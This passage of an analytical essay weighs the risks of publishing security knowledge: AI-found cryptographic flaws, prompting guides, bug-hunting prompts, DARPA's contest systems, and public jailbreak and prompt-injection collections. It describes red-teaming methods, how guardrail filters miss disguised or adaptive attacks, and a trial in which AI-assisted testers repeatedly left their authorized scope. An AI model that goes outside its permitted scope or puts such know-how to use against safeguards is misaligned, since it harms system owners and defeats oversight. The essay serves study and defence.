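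The Government Digital Service, which sets technical standards for British departments, responded on 14 May with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. Its main recommendation was "Keep open by default". It argued that closing everything costs money and reduces both reuse and scrutiny, so departments should close code sparingly and deliberately. The guidance did not name the NHS, but Terence Eden, a former civil servant who had followed the affair, read it as a rebuke. Willison, who reports all this, thinks the NHS made a poor decision.

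Swire's questions help to sort out who is right. Closing a repository does not recall the copies that others have already made, and attackers can still probe a public website as often as they like. Hiding the code therefore protects mainly what the NHS writes from now on, and only from attackers who need to read it. This is useful if the NHS knows of flaws and needs a few weeks to repair them, and the guidance allows for such cases. Hiding the code permanently is a poor arrangement, because the flaws remain and the outsiders who might report them can no longer read it. Calif and Wiz could audit PHP because its code is public, but it had been public for decades and its many readers missed the problem until 2024.

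### When a fix takes years

In all these cases someone could write a patch within weeks or months. The remedy is much slower for a discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both moved up their own switch to the newer US post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses do not affect those standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

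Replacing an algorithm is harder than patching a program because both ends of every connection have to change, including bank cards, cars, industrial controllers and devices whose makers have gone out of business. The US standards institute NIST published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and its draft plan that November proposed retiring the older public-key methods by 2035. Even a completed switch cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. Under the inequality from the model above, (1 − w)s > 1 − c, publishing an attack in these conditions is hard to justify. If nine tenths of the attacks would come before a perfect replacement is in place, publication would prevent only a tenth of them, so it would help only if more than 90% of able attackers already knew the method.

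But defenders here do not need the method. An administrator can switch to the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail, whereas someone repairing PHP has to know which line is wrong. This makes the details easier to withhold than in almost any software case. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. But people who must pay for an expensive migration will want some proof that it is urgent. EFF made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in 2019. This time there is outside confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which was briefed by the US. It called the discovery new and valid and said that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research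 Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which online finance relies on.

According to The New York Times, as summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency asked both companies to stop this line of research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement of 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

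Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Two companies' separate discoveries make that hard to dispute, although both have models that few others can match. A pause of a few months might still have let some networks switch before anyone else caught up, but it would also have delayed the search for further weaknesses, perhaps including ones in the standards that everyone is now hurrying to adopt.

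## Public prompting guides and published bug-hunting prompts

General advice on prompting reaches attackers along with everyone else. How much this matters depends on how much the advice improves on a plain request and on who benefits. Researchers have measured the improvement many times, mostly on exam questions. Finding out who benefits requires trials with people, which are slower and rarer.

### What the guides teach

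Many early surveys of prompting covered a single field, such as software engineering or the teaching of computer science. Schulhoff and colleagues set out to cover the whole subject and standardise its vocabulary. Much prompting advice comes down to four ideas: putting worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern, splitting a large task into steps, asking for the reasoning before the answer, and having the model check its own work. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) turns the survey by Schulhoff and colleagues into a quick-start guide for life scientists, with examples from research.

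Asking a language model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, can improve its answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave an open-weight model from the Qwen family a school arithmetic problem: Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3, so by what number should he multiply 10? The answer is 3/2. When the researchers began the answer themselves and stopped the model after a few words, it produced 10 × 3/2, the whole calculation instead of the number. When they added "Let's think step by step", it wrote out its working and got 3/2. The technique helps because a model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the model can use the intermediate results it has already written.

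Recent guides spend less time on wording. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) cites Anthropic's view that wording now matters less than the choice of context, meaning everything in the model's input when it answers. It also lists "think step by step" among the tricks that have become less useful, at least for models that already reason before they answer.

### What the techniques add on recent models

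Careful prompting helped early models more than later ones. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* reports that it raised scores on a medical school midterm from 59.2% to 69.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 81.4% to 84.6% for GPT-4. GPT-4o and two later reasoning models did not improve significantly. This is partly a ceiling effect, since those models already answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

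*Prompting Science Report 1*, the first in the Wharton School's series on prompting, describes a harder test. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each under each of four prompts. Phrasing the request politely or as an order made almost no difference on average, but it could make a huge difference on single questions. With the polite version, GPT-4o did 61 percentage points better on one question and 63 points worse on another. A user can't know in advance which phrasing will do better on a given question.

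One instruction, a line telling the model how to format its answer, did help consistently. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 12.1. The difference almost disappeared when Meincke and colleagues counted a question as passed if most of the attempts were right, so the line made the models more consistent but apparently not more knowledgeable.

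Neither model in the Wharton test was a reasoning model. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared both kinds. They ran eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, keeping the questions, settings and answer-extraction method the same. On eight models that did not reason by themselves, five techniques for eliciting reasoning raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points over a direct question, which scored about 48%. The differences among the five were too small to separate from chance, so it hardly mattered which one a user had read about. On four models that did, no technique changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points. Switching on a model's reasoning mode raised accuracy more, by 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4, but that is a setting and takes no skill at prompting.

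Ariel and colleagues show that written reasoning still helps models, but that the way researchers measure it can hide the benefit. Measuring what chain-of-thought prompting adds requires a direct answer for comparison. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they checked, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer, and models often do. With the arithmetic problem above, the same model wrote out its working even when the prompt asked for the final answer alone, and got it right. Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, was the most accurate of the 36 models they tested. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, and by 16.0 points over answers they had cut short.

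The smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish, because nobody limits the length of the answers an attacker gets. Someone who has never read a prompting guide gets the model's default answer, which now usually includes the reasoning. The open-weight models in the study gave long answers to every question on a school mathematics test, even when the prompt didn't mention showing working. The technique still works, but knowing about it helps much less than it did in 2023.

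Following a guide written for an earlier generation of models may also give worse results than following none. On the same school test, five examples that showed answers without working lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average. The models copied the short format and nearly stopped reasoning, as the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

The decline is not uniform. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), two prompting techniques improved GPT-5-Thinking's performance on a planning task but worsened that of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested elaborate prompts with three models on 36 clinical cases. The prompts helped with choosing diagnostic tests, which the models had found hardest, but had mixed or harmful effects on the other four tasks.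 Gains seem to persist on tasks that a model still struggles with. An attacker would want help with those same tasks, so the averages from exam questions may understate how much good prompting helps near the limit of a model's ability.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) gives a different reason why prompting skill keeps its value. It argues that users change how they write prompts as models improve, and that they must do so to get the full benefit of a better model. If so, the skill comes mainly from practice with the current model, and a library of fixed prompts becomes outdated. Software may also take over some of the work. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), itself a public survey of techniques, predicts tools that tune prompts automatically and warns that they will make jailbreaking easier.

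### Trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known trial of AI help for would-be biologists, which took place in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

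Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no AI. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. It also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate, had no effect or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected roughly 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

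The result is often useful in arguments about biological risk, but it provides little evidence about prompting skill. The trial varied participants' access to AI but not their training. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models, including prompting, before being randomly assigned to groups. The results therefore can't show whether the course helped or whether a better one would have changed the outcome.

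Hong and colleagues suspect that using the models well may take more prompting expertise than people can gain in four hours. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have looked at their cells. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users, but this is weak evidence, since a person may write many prompts because the early ones failed. The other explanation, which has nothing to do with phrasing, is that the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and a novice could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A prompting guide does not teach anyone what healthy cells look like. The models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the comparison between the groups is also out of date.

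Novices gain far more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet the models alone often beat the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people failed to draw out the models' best work. But a lack of clever prompting techniques doesn't explain the gap on the short-answer tests with fixed options, where the models working alone received only the question, with no worked examples. Many novices would have scored higher on those tests by pasting in the question and copying out the answer.

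Only a few trials vary the training itself. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) assigned 164 law students to sit an exam with no AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group with access. Part of that difference may come from students who would not have used the model without training. If those students benefited from using it, 0.27 points is an upper limit on the gain from better prompting among students who would have used the model anyway.

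Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, also found uneven gains in a randomised experiment where people taught themselves a technical subject. People benefited more from AI if they were skilled at getting useful output from the model, discarding the rest and checking what remained. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who benefited. Giving people conceptual maps made the gains more even. In a live hacking contest, by contrast, subject knowledge seemed to matter. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes less expert players "answer shopping", repeatedly sending much the same prompt in the hope of a better reply, with little success.

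So some training does help people who are not yet using the tools well, and an attacker can presumably learn from it as readily as a law student. But there is little to withhold. If ten minutes of training is enough to produce a measurable gain, one person can easily pass it on to another. In the first section's model, nearly every able attacker either knows this already or could learn it within a day, so c is close to 1, and publishing general guides can do hardly any extra harm.

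### Heelan's prompts

Instructions for finding software flaws ought to be a harder case. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published some in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan had found a flaw by hand while reading the code for ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Heelan wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 model would have found it too.

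Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, said what kind of flaw to look for, described what ksmbd does and how someone might attack it, and instructed it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, and in 66 it wrongly concluded that the code was clean. Another 28 reports were false alarms, or 3.5 for every correct report. (The figures add up to 102.) On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw three times and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

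Next, Heelan widened the search to about 12,000 lines of code. The model now found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but the other reports included a flaw he had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. He estimated the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. From the report of the new flaw, he also learned that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because two connections can share one session. Reports from some of the earlier runs had already included this problem.

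Heelan put the prompts on GitHub, and by the time of the post the new flaw had a fix. It is hard to argue that the prompts themselves helped attackers. Heelan calls the main one "speculative" and says he had not tested whether it helped or hindered. In the experiment, a better model raised the hit rate from zero to 8%, and giving the model more code cut it from 8% to 1%. Choosing which code to show the model takes expertise, and the post clearly explains how to do it. But someone without that expertise can make up for much of it by running the model more often. If runs are independent, a flaw that turns up in 8% of them has a 90% chance of turning up at least once in 28 runs, which would also produce about eight false alarms.

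Reading those reports is harder to automate. Someone had to work out which of the many claims about kernel memory were true, and in 2025 that took a person who could probably have written the prompts unaided. Few people, then, both needed the published prompts and could check the results. That group shrank further within a year, when Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws in well-known software by doing little more than asking a model to look for them.

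The news was probably more useful than the prompts. Heelan said that people who look for vulnerabilities should start paying close attention to these models, advice that is equally useful to attackers and defenders. CIRCL (2025), the Luxembourg centre that handles computer security incidents, logged a link to his post on a Telegram channel on 22 May, the day the post appeared. The log entry is evidence of interest, but not that anybody on the channel ran the prompts or found a flaw with them.

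### The AI Cyber Challenge

A much larger release followed three months later. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent two years running a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The seven finalists competed for $8.5 million, and DARPA had announced that their systems would become open source afterwards. Besides prompts, each system included software to choose the code, run the models, test whether a suspected flaw was real, write a patch and check that it worked. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research contributed to one of the systems, reported that the finalists together found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted.

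DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) named Team Atlanta as the winner on 8 August. Four of the systems became public that day, according to CyberScoop, and the other three were to follow within weeks. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, wanted developers to use the technology in their daily work to remove flaws before a program shipped. He also hoped outsiders would improve the systems.

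The teams that built these systems have used them most. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Team Atlanta found flaws in U-Boot, which boots many embedded devices. Theori, which came third, sells its system as a product called Xint. Trail of Bits, which came second, works with the US health department on medical devices, but had to build an entirely new system for that work.

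All this is good for defence, but it is weak evidence that publishing the code helps. The finalists would have had their systems even if the code had stayed private, and prize money gave them a reason to use them. Stronger evidence would be a maintainer or hospital with no link to the contest downloading one of the systems and fixing something with it. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes Team Atlanta's effort to make that easier, a project with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to standardise the systems for everyday use. Price may also encourage adoption. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company can spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and get little for it, though Brunson's firm has an interest in saying so.

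None of these accounts names an attacker who has used a finalist's system, but this is weak evidence that none has, because attackers do not publish case studies. Unlike Heelan's prompts, the systems favour defenders by design, because a large part of each one is for writing and testing patches, which an intruder has no use for.

### Source code, permission and patches

Defenders are thought to gain more from such tools because they have the source code, have permission to test the system thoroughly, and can fix what they find. The standard reply is that a defender has to fix every vulnerability, while an attacker needs only one.

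Having source code is an advantage only when the other side lacks it, and everyone has the code for Linux and PHP. It does help with closed products, and Brunson says AI still struggles with compiled firmware. But attackers can do a good deal without source code. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 security testers eight hours to break into a practice network from outside, without source code. They paired the testers by experience and let one of each pair use a coding assistant with a DeepSeek model. Testers with AI scored an average of 65.95 for the flaws they demonstrated, compared with 26.75 for those without. More tellingly, 65% of testers with AI got past the outer servers into the internal network, compared with 15% of those without.

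Like the laboratory trial, this one varied access to AI, not training in prompting, but it does suggest where human skill still mattered. The same model running alone scored 76, better than the average tester with AI, but never got a foothold inside. The testers who did get in kept intervening, most often to tell the model what to do next, which required knowledge of networks. The highest score, 158, went to someone with no AI.

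Permission to test a system brings burdens as well as privileges. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI went outside the area they were authorized to test, 505 times in all, compared with two of the 20 without AI. A professional has to prevent this, or at least explain it to a client, while an intruder doesn't. Permission also takes time to get. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that some infrastructure companies wanted the help but could not get the necessary approvals, while others thought their own staff were enough. Theori had signed fewer than five infrastructure customers.

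The ability to patch flaws is the strongest of the three advantages, but only if someone has time to do it. Many maintainers have backlogs of unfixed flaws and lack the time.

How much an attacker gains from needing only one remaining flaw depends on how often the two sides find the same flaws. For a rough calculation using Heelan's two hit rates, suppose a program has five flaws, the defender runs a tool 100 times and fixes everything it finds, and then an attacker runs the same tool 100 times. If each run has an 8% chance of finding any given flaw, the defender will almost certainly find all five, and the attacker has about one chance in a thousand of finding one that was missed. If each run has a 1% chance, the defender has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing any given flaw, and the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a flaw the defender missed. Each flaw therefore has a 23% chance of being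 missed by the defender and found by the attacker, and there is a 73% chance that this happens with at least one of the five.

Both sides of the argument are right, but about different flaws. If a tool finds certain flaws easily, a defender who runs it first leaves none of them for an attacker with the same published tool. Attackers have the advantage with flaws the tool rarely finds, because they need only one, unless the defender is willing to run the tool many more times. With 500 runs before the attacker's 100, the chance of a break-in falls from 73% to about 2%.

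The calculation favours defenders by assuming that they recognise every true report. With 50 false alarms for each real finding, a defender has to read every report, whereas an attacker can stop at the first one that works. This is why the patch-testing and validation in the DARPA systems matter more than the prompts. The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same tool. Yu and colleagues found that testers using the same model tended to follow similar paths, which favours a defender who tests those paths first. But the group without AI found 16 flaws that nobody in the AI group did, 11 of them serious.

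Publishing a bug-hunting system therefore helps defenders most when they run it early and often on software they can repair. Firefox and Linux kernel developers can do this. A water utility with old controllers may not be able to, and an attacker can download the same system and use it against the utility's equipment without waiting for approval.

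## Public collections of attack prompts: the 2025 dispute

The systems from DARPA's contest could find a flaw, then write and test a patch. A collection of attack prompts only lists texts that have made AI systems misbehave, so readers have to work out the defence themselves. Red teams and academics post such collections so that others can test with them. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), for example, released more than 563,000 prompt injections written by players of an online game, along with 118,000 prompts meant to resist them.

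On 24 November 2025, Disesdi Susanna Cox, a security researcher who writes the newsletter *Angles of Attack*, objected to the practice in a post titled *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*. OPSEC, short for operational security, means keeping adversaries from learning how you work. Daniel Miessler's reply, dated the same day, quotes much of the post. Both have a commercial interest in the question, since Cox trains companies to analyse threats to their AI systems and Miessler works in testing such systems.

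### Cox's case

In a passage that Miessler reproduces, Cox wrote of these attacks that "there is no security fix" and that blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves endless variants. On this view, publishing a working prompt does harm because attackers can change it slightly and try again instead of searching blindly. Even a prompt that the developer has already blocked is useful to them, because similar prompts may still work. Cox concluded that a red team which posts its test prompts is "endangering every client you ever had".

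The technical basis is Cox and Bunzel's *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), published the same month. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that inputs which fool one neural network often fool others, and that there are far too many of them for a tester to cover. They report no experiment of their own, and the measurements they rely on come mostly from image recognition. Their advice is milder than the newsletter's. Since nobody can test everything, they want testers to choose attacks that give the broadest possible coverage and so make attacking harder. Miessler recommends the same kind of partial defence.

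Cox later found support in a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST. According to the proof, for any guardrail (a filter or rule that screens a model's inputs or outputs), there is some prompt that breaks it. In *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*, Cox (2026) treated the proof as settling the argument and called published prompts "easily iterable starting points".

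But a proof that a breaking prompt exists doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find it, or how much time a public collection would save. The dispute is about these two quantities, and neither Cox nor Miessler measured them. Vassilev's practical advice also differs from Cox's. According to NIST, he recommends constant red teaming and continuous updates to guardrails, which would make successful attacks far more difficult but never impossible. Cox calls current AI red teaming worthless and instead trusts continuous monitoring of the system in use.

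### Miessler's replies

Miessler answers "Potentially true, yes" to the claim that a blocked prompt can become an attacker's key to the whole system. But he objects that capable attackers did not need the help, because they had already automated the search. He says that he and many others can now get a model to build the necessary software with a single prompt. He also stands by partial defences that stop between 50% and 90% of attacks.

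Miessler responds to the concern about clients by saying that the testers he knows do not publish any prompt that worked on a customer. They may describe the technique, or the category if it is new. This is good practice, but he is describing only careful testers he knows, and the practice does not fully answer Cox. Sophos, a security company, points out that many firms build their products on the same few models, so an attacker can reuse one jailbreak against all of them. A prompt can therefore endanger a client it was never tried on. Sophos developed a defence that introduces small variations between deployments, so that a prompt written for one is less likely to work on another.

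Miessler also argues that Cox must show why prompts differ from older attack tools. He cites his own AI system's analysis of those tools' record, in which more than 64 software agents argued the two sides. He calls the results mixed but favourable to openness, though a debate among models is a poor substitute for data on attacks.

### Zero-day or Metasploit module?

Miessler asks in the subtitle whether prompt injection strings are zero-days or Metasploit modules. Attack prompts resemble both in some ways. Coordinated disclosure keeps a zero-day private at first, while a Metasploit module packages a flaw that is usually already public.

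| | Zero-day | Metasploit module | Attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix available at publication | None | Usually | None for the underlying weakness, but a developer can block the wording |
| Effect of a fix | Ends the exploit on updated machines | Ends the exploit on updated machines | Stops that wording and some of its variants |
| Skill needed to use it | Varies | Little | Often none beyond copying |
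| Cost of finding another | High, until AI tools lowered it | Moderate, since the flaw is known | Low |
| Use to a defender | Writing the patch | Checking that the patch is in place | Training and testing filters |

Attack prompts resemble zero-days in that they have no full remedy, and Miessler calls this the best version of Cox's argument. It supports her less well than it seems to, because coordinated disclosure only asks researchers to wait for a patch. If no patch will ever come, Cox is asking for permanent secrecy. That can be right where defenders have no good options, as Shevlane and Dafoe thought was the case with master keys, but secrecy is hard to maintain when thousands of people are looking for the same thing.

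Cox's two main claims are also in tension. Zero-days are worth hiding because they are rare and take work to find. NIST reports Vassilev's remark that such exploits often required the resources of a state, while the ways to hide harmful intent in ordinary language are effectively limitless. If attack prompts are that plentiful, hiding one does little to hinder an attacker. Cox would answer that the first working prompt is hard to find and the rest follow from it. That is true for attackers who work by hand but not for those with a decent search program, so the argument depends on how many attackers have such a program.

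In use, a prompt is more like a Metasploit module, because people can run it without understanding it and defenders can test their own systems with it. An administrator has good reason to think a flaw is gone when a module fails against a patched server, but a company whose chatbot resists a public prompt can't conclude as much, because a different wording may still work. A prompt that succeeds is more informative, since it reveals a problem that any reader of the collection could exploit.

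### Filters trained from a few examples

Miessler's case depends on defenders being able to turn published attacks into protection. They usually do this by retraining the filter that screens a model's input, which is far smaller than the model and easier to change. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They gave the defence one successful attack from each of six strategies. A language model then wrote about a thousand imitations for each strategy, aimed at various harmful requests, and the researchers trained the filter on these and on harmless queries.

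Averaged over three chatbots, further attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and altered versions new to the filter succeeded 93.6% less often. The filter refused hardly any more harmless queries than it had originally. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of all these attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them.

Blocking a known prompt can also block many of its variants, which Cox's argument leaves out. But the researchers had fixed the altered versions in advance, and nobody probed the new filter for gaps. The model that wrote the imitations was also open-weight, so an attacker could use it to produce variants just as easily. Defences tuned to known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them, and Peng and colleagues note that people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

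A persistent attacker can get past a partial defence. Suppose each attempt is independent of the last. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, the top of Miessler's range, an attacker needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of getting through. If only 1.3% succeed, the attacker needs about 176. A program can easily make that many tries, but a person typing into a chat window would need a long evening, giving the company many chances to notice and close the account. Filters and the monitoring Cox favours therefore work better together than either does alone.

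Peng and colleagues say that quick retraining is enough only if the company notices a new attack soon after it appears and each failure is fairly harmless, so the company has time to repair the filter before the damage mounts up. If a single answer could do serious harm, retraining the filter after the first failure would be too late.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later studied how long such a filter stays effective. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, drawing on two public jailbreak collections, one of them a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand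 harmless queries.

Here public collections clearly helped defenders, at least those doing research. They may also have made attacks easier to recognise, because people who copy the most popular prompt from a website all send much the same text. Part of this regularity comes from the method, since Piet and colleagues simulated much of the attack traffic by sampling prompts according to their votes. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. The result therefore applies to people who copy prompts, and much less to the skilled attackers Miessler has in mind.

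*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed how badly a filter can do when nobody updates it. Meta's LlamaGuard caught 72% of a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12% to 50% of the same requests when they were disguised with one of three methods absent from its training. The paper's own filter picks out inputs that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two small updates, though the slowest case took 38.

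The fullest account of such a system in use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's staff describe each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then produce about 4,000 labelled texts, half of them harmless, and the filter trains on the more instructive ones. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language that the models write poorly, and people took over.

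Some of those threats were harmful subjects the filter had never covered, and three of the cases that Ming and colleagues examine closely were new jailbreak techniques. On those three, the filter's scores rose from 58–84 to 96–98 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. It also scored 92–97 on attacks that the team reproduced from other researchers' published methods and kept out of the training data. Yang and colleagues' filter did fairly well on the jailbreaks in the same comparison but never flagged requests on two of the harmful subjects, because those requests looked like ordinary text.

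It is less clear how much of this Sangfor owes to publication. Its staff collect new techniques from customers, their own red team, recent preprints and security forums, but Ming and colleagues do not say how much each contributed. Every threat in the study had already got past the filter in customers' traffic. A company that monitors its traffic closely may find the examples it needs without a public collection, but only after someone has used them against it.

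None of these percentages can rank one defence against another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates involve unlike things or rely on poor measurements. But the speed of the updates can be used in the first section's model. Suppose a published technique stays in use for 30 days and the filter takes one day to catch up, so that w is about 0.03. If the new filter stops 90% of attacks, publication lowers harm once more than 13% of able attackers already knew the technique. If it stops 50%, the threshold is 52%. Both ends of Miessler's range may be worthwhile reductions in risk, but the case for publishing is much stronger at the upper end. For a company that never updates its filter, s is zero and publication can only increase harm.

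### Do attackers use the public prompts?

In early 2025 Google reported on hackers' attempts to misuse its Gemini model. According to Computer Weekly, it saw a "handful" of cases in which hackers experimented with publicly known jailbreak prompts, and in one, an organised group of the kind that states often back pasted public prompts into Gemini. The attempts failed, TechTarget reports, and Google saw no original or persistent prompt attacks.

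This fits neither side's view well. Miessler expects capable attackers to have their own methods, but this serious group copied from the internet. Cox expects public prompts to work for attackers, but these didn't, perhaps because Google could read the same collections. The evidence covers only the attempts Google noticed, and a hacker with a prompt that worked would have been harder to spot.

Google's later reporting is less reassuring. Google Cloud describes attackers moving beyond what it saw in 2024. It also lists a publicly available hacking tool, already seen in real operations, that contains prompts meant to get it past AI-based security software. Public prompts can also keep working on newer models than the one they were written for. *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its open-weight successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.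 How long a published prompt keeps working seems to depend on whether anyone trains models to resist it.

The evidence on automation favours Miessler, because an attacker with a program as good as OpenAI's GPT-Red has no use for a public list. GPT-Red automatically sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again. In a test on GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI had already observed that an earlier system of this kind improves as the underlying models do.

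OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train its own models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. One class of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now worked less than 10% of the time. The model also resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that figure is the least informative of the three because the model had trained against GPT-Red. These are large gains against a weakness that Cox calls unpatchable, and OpenAI made them without publishing GPT-Red.

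### Weakness, class, wording and tools

Cox and Miessler both write as if there were one thing to publish or withhold, but they disagree less than they seem to when its parts are considered separately. Neither would hide the existence of prompt injection, which attackers have known about for years.

A description of a new class of attack mainly helps people who maintain filters. They can use it to decide what to look for in their own traffic, and a system like Sangfor's can do most of the remaining work with a few dozen examples. Skilled attackers also benefit, and so do unskilled ones who have a capable model willing to turn the description into prompts, but both have to do some work first. Miessler's colleagues publish descriptions of this kind, and Cox's complaint about prompt libraries hardly applies to them.

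Her complaint applies most strongly to exact wording, which helps the weakest attackers most, especially against products whose owners never update them. Defenders need surprisingly little of it, since Peng and colleagues needed only one example per strategy to train their filter. Large collections are still useful for comparing defences, though benchmark results can also be published without the prompts.

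The first few prompts of a new class matter far more to both attackers and defenders than later ones, and a researcher can send those first few directly to the developer. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring with jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute had found and reported to it. A small filter company that gets its examples from forums and preprints has no such arrangement, and would lose some of those examples if every researcher reported prompts only to developers.

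Attack tools are already plentiful. Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, counts more than 2,000 automated red-teaming systems and says that nearly all of them work against any model or defence. He concludes that companies learn little from the tools, because they always find something, and that the filters sold as a remedy don't work either. This conclusion suits neither Cox nor Miessler. The results from Sangfor and OpenAI suggest he is too pessimistic about defences, at least those that are kept up to date.

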